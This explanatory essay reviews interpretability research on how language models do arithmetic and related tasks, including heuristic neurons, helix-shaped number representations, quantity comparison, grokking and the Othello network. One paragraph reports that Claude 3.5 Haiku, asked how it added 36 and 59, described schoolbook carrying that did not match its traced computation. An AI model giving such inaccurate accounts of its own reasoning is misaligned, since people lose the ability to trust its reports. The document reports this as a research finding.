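The model uses 3,200 neurons for 90,601 additions, or about one for every 28. It has therefore not memorised a table, but it has far more parts than the school procedure has steps. The number of neurons depends somewhat on the method, because Nikankin and colleagues chose how many to keep. They also chose the five types of heuristic by eye, and counted a neuron as matching a heuristic if the heuristic fitted at least 60 per cent of the problems that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91 per cent of the neurons matched at least one heuristic.

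The comparison with school arithmetic is also imperfect, because Llama3-8B has a single token for each whole number up to 999 and so receives 226 as one unit instead of three digits. It would have to work out the digits before it could add them in columns. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models which read one digit at a time may work differently.

### From symbols to words and code

Learned patterns tied to the symbols "226 − 68 =" would be of little use for a word problem about 226 apples. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They listed the most important neurons for each format, then looked for neurons on all three lists.

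The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons made the model's answers much worse in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The model also performed almost normally on addition and subtraction when Naganna and colleagues kept 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and set the other neurons in the later layers to their average activity.

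They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. These neurons act at the point where the model produces its answer, so copying their activity from a correct run largely copies the correct answer. The result therefore shows that the same neurons carry the answer in every format, but not how the model computes it.

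The neurons' roles changed more between formats than their importance did. On average, 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons had exactly the same types in all three formats. The figure was 53.9 per cent for addition and between 20 and 25 per cent for the other operations. The test is strict, because a neuron can have several types and fails if even one changes. The average overlap between two formats was 75 per cent. The heuristics therefore seem to be more general than a list of memorised symbols, but a label such as "detects results between 150 and 180" may describe a neuron well in only one format.

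### Comparing quantities

Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m also has a short exact procedure, which is to convert both to the same unit and see which number is larger. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven models on such questions. They measured how close each comparison was with

margin = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂),

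where *r* is the number and *s* the size of the unit. With logarithms to base 10, the numbers 110 and 1.2 differ by 1.96, and the units differ by −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer, using different information about the two quantities. The table gives the share of the variation that each prediction explained for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close comparisons have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

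| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 69% | 2% |
| The exact difference in numbers and in units | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

When two lengths are close, the one with the larger number usually has the smaller unit, so the two cues favor different answers. In these cases, the model's preference depended mostly on the cues and hardly at all on the true lengths.

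Sasaki and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity. Changing the parts that corresponded to the difference in numbers and the difference in units shifted the answer as predicted, and worked better than changing the parts that corresponded to each quantity's full size. But the researchers predicted the new answer by adding the two differences, which is the correct rule, so a model that calculated both differences precisely and added them would pass the same test. The evidence for rough cues therefore comes mainly from the table. Sasaki and colleagues warn that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism, and offer the heuristics as a simpler description of what the model does.

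A related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers often converted the units correctly, although for easy comparisons it sometimes just wrote that one quantity was clearly larger. A model may therefore use rough cues when it must answer immediately and a compact procedure when it can write down the steps.

### Addition as turning dials

Other researchers have found something closer to a general algorithm in some of the same models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and a later version of Llama. They found that these models represent a number *a* partly by its position on a line and partly by its position on several circles, given by

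cos(2π*a* / *T*) and sin(2π*a* / *T*), with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each circle is like a dial that returns to its starting point after *T* steps. The ten-step dial gives the last digit, and the two-step dial shows whether the number is odd or even. The line and circles together form a helix. To add two numbers, the model could turn each of the first number's dials by the amount shown on the second number's matching dial.

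| Steps on the dial | 36 | 59 | 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

If the network used only the dial with 100 steps, a small error would give 94 or 96 instead of 95, because neighbouring numbers on that dial are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the dial with ten steps, they are 36 degrees apart. Using several dials makes the answer more reliable, much as decimal notation does. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are a set of dials with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

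To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, which consists of the line and four circles, the researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced its activity for the first number with activity from a different sum. Inserting the full activity raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Inserting only the part described by the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. When the task was multiplying by 1.5, the helix achieved only 66 per cent of the full effect, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

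They also traced the stages of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 produce the dials for the sum, and later layers turn these into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the operation that combines the two sets of dials. They suspect that the model uses the identity

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*,

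as the title of their paper suggests, but they have not shown this. They also accept that the method may be one of several working together, since the dials for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had earlier found similar repeating patterns in a version of GPT-2 trained further on addition. Fourier analysis describes a pattern as a sum of waves, and each dial corresponds to one wave. Nikankin and colleagues replied that these waves are only part of a more complex mechanism.

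The two accounts overlap. A neuron that detects results ending in 8 responds to every tenth number, so it also reads the dial with ten steps. A neuron that detects results from 150 to 180 could be reading part of a slower dial. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of its original accuracy.

Researchers still dispute how the model combines the two numbers. A bag of heuristics would have many separate neurons that each cover some combinations, while the dial method would use the same operation for every pair. Nikankin and colleagues switched off one heuristic at a time, but their experiment doesn't show which method the model uses, because removing neurons that read one part of a dial would also damage some sums more than others. Someone would have to isolate the step that combines the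 numbers and check whether it works the same way for all pairs.

### An approximate path and an exact one

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths that run in parallel. One estimates the sum from the approximate size of both numbers and gets roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorised table to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

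This mechanism contains a small pattern library, the table of one-digit additions, but also a general way of using it. The part that adds 6 and 9 was active in many contexts that did not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the publication year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced it with the part that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

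The researchers also asked the model how it had found 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the schoolbook explanation, but it doesn't match the calculation they had traced. The model had learned from text how people explain addition, and had separately learned to add. Chess masters' accounts of how they saw a position can be similarly misleading.

### Networks that learn only arithmetic

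Small networks trained only on arithmetic sometimes learn a more orderly method. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez found that a one-layer network handled each digit in a separate, parallel stream and used different algorithms for different digit positions. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez trained an accurate network for six-digit addition and worked out its algorithms. They then copied its parameters into a larger network, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network reused the addition circuits for both operations.

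Some networks memorise answers at first and replace them later. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had memorised its examples and seemed to have stopped improving, but after much more training it suddenly began to solve new examples too. This change is called grokking, and it usually comes with a fall in the network's description length. One of the best-studied cases is addition on a single dial, like adding hours on a clock. Researchers studying this case first found the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in language models.

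These small networks also answer in a single pass, so the limited number of steps in a pass can't fully explain why language models use heuristics. But the small networks have an easier job, because each learns only one task, and those that Quirke and colleagues studied receive numbers digit by digit. A general language model spends only a tiny part of its training on sums, and a heuristic that is right most of the time already removes most of the error.

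The order in which models learn also suggests that they rely on heuristics. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng et al.) reports that models learning multiplication first pick up shortcuts that depend on few input tokens, and add more complicated ones later. A simple shortcut can work for the last digit of a product because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while a middle digit can depend on nearly all of their digits. Nikankin and colleagues similarly found that Pythia-6.9B built up its heuristics gradually, with no sign that it used a different method first or switched to one later.

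### Othello

Networks may have learned their arithmetic heuristics from human text. Othello allows a test with data that contain no human skill. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A short program can track the board by checking in eight directions from each new disc.

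In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in millions of random Othello games, giving it only the list of moves. Its predictions were almost always legal. The researchers could also read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they changed the board represented there, the predicted moves changed to match.

The network therefore keeps track of the board, but apparently without using the short program. In 2024, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues reported that the network uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, is active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is usually right, but it fails if D4 is empty and the move captured discs in another direction. The neuron detects this arrangement only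 in that one place, so other neurons have to detect it elsewhere on the board. The researchers thought such a bag of heuristics was the best explanation, though they could not rule out that the network had also learned a single short algorithm.

The network has ample room for separate rules. A capture needs a new disc and another disc of the same colour in the same row, column or diagonal, with at least one square between them. The Othello board has 1,036 such pairs of start and end squares. The network has about 16,000 neurons of the relevant kind, which is enough even if each pair needs several rules. Training rewards accurate predictions, not short descriptions, so the network gains little from merging these rules into one.

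Nikankin and colleagues argue that heuristics are more surprising in arithmetic than in a board game, because local rules can be enough to predict legal moves, while no single heuristic is likely to cover every result of a sum. But the Othello network provides clearer evidence about why networks learn heuristics. Its training games came from a short program that chose moves at random, so neither an expert teacher nor a complicated task can explain its large set of rules.

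### How people add

People add the way they multiply, by combining a small set of memorized facts with a procedure. There are 100 sums of two single digits, or 55 if the order doesn't matter. Someone who knows these and can carry from one column to the next can add numbers of any length on paper. They don't have to keep much in memory as they work, because they write down the intermediate results.

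People do not always recall even the 55 sums from memory. In 1996, Jo-Anne LeFevre, Gregory Sadesky and Jeffrey Bisanz asked university students to add pairs of single digits and say after each one how they had found the answer. The students reported remembering it about 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise they counted or used an easier sum, such as 8 + 2 + 5 for 8 + 7. They used these methods mainly when the total was above ten, which explained most of the extra time that larger sums took. Such reports are not fully reliable, since later research found that the wording of the instructions affects how often people say they remembered the answer.

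The students therefore recalled familiar sums and worked out the rest with short procedures, one step at a time. A language model that answers immediately applies many cues at once and adds up their effects. The model is more like the students when it writes out its working one column at a time, although it may still get results such as 6 + 9 from the same heuristic neurons.

### Whether every network is a bag of heuristics

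Some people believe this description applies to neural networks in general. The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defines a heuristic as a simple, local and understandable function that the network learned from its training data. On this view, networks handle new situations by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The essay suggests that each output might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics. It allows that networks can search or plan, but proposes that they do so through heuristics. This would include the look-ahead that researchers found in the chess network Leela.

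The idea's main weakness, also noted in the essay, is that almost any calculation can be broken down into simple functions if any number of them is allowed. A pocket calculator consists of logic gates, each of which follows a rule as simple as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". Each gate would count as a heuristic under the essay's definition, but together the gates carry out a general procedure for addition. Studies may also overestimate how common heuristics are, because a simple rule in one neuron is easier to find than a procedure spread over several layers.

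One reader replied that the hypothesis would make predictions only if it limited the size of heuristics and how they combine. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five others and affect fewer than five, or pass on no more than 30 bits of information. The essay's author agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger but preferred to choose them after more experiments.

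Researchers could also test the claim by measuring how the number of parts a network needs grows with the task. Enlarging an Othello board from 8 by 8 squares to 12 by 12 would raise the combinations of start and end square from 1,036 to 4,180, so a network with a separate rule for each would need four times as many rules. A program that searches outward from each new disc would need only a different board size. Similarly, someone who can add three-digit numbers in columns needs no new facts to add six-digit ones, while neurons that detect results between 150 and 180 are no help with results in the hundreds of thousands. A network that needs many more neurons as the numbers get longer has a bag of heuristics in a sense that a calculator does not. The studies of heuristic neurons in arithmetic can't show this growth, because they used only numbers small enough to fit in a single token.
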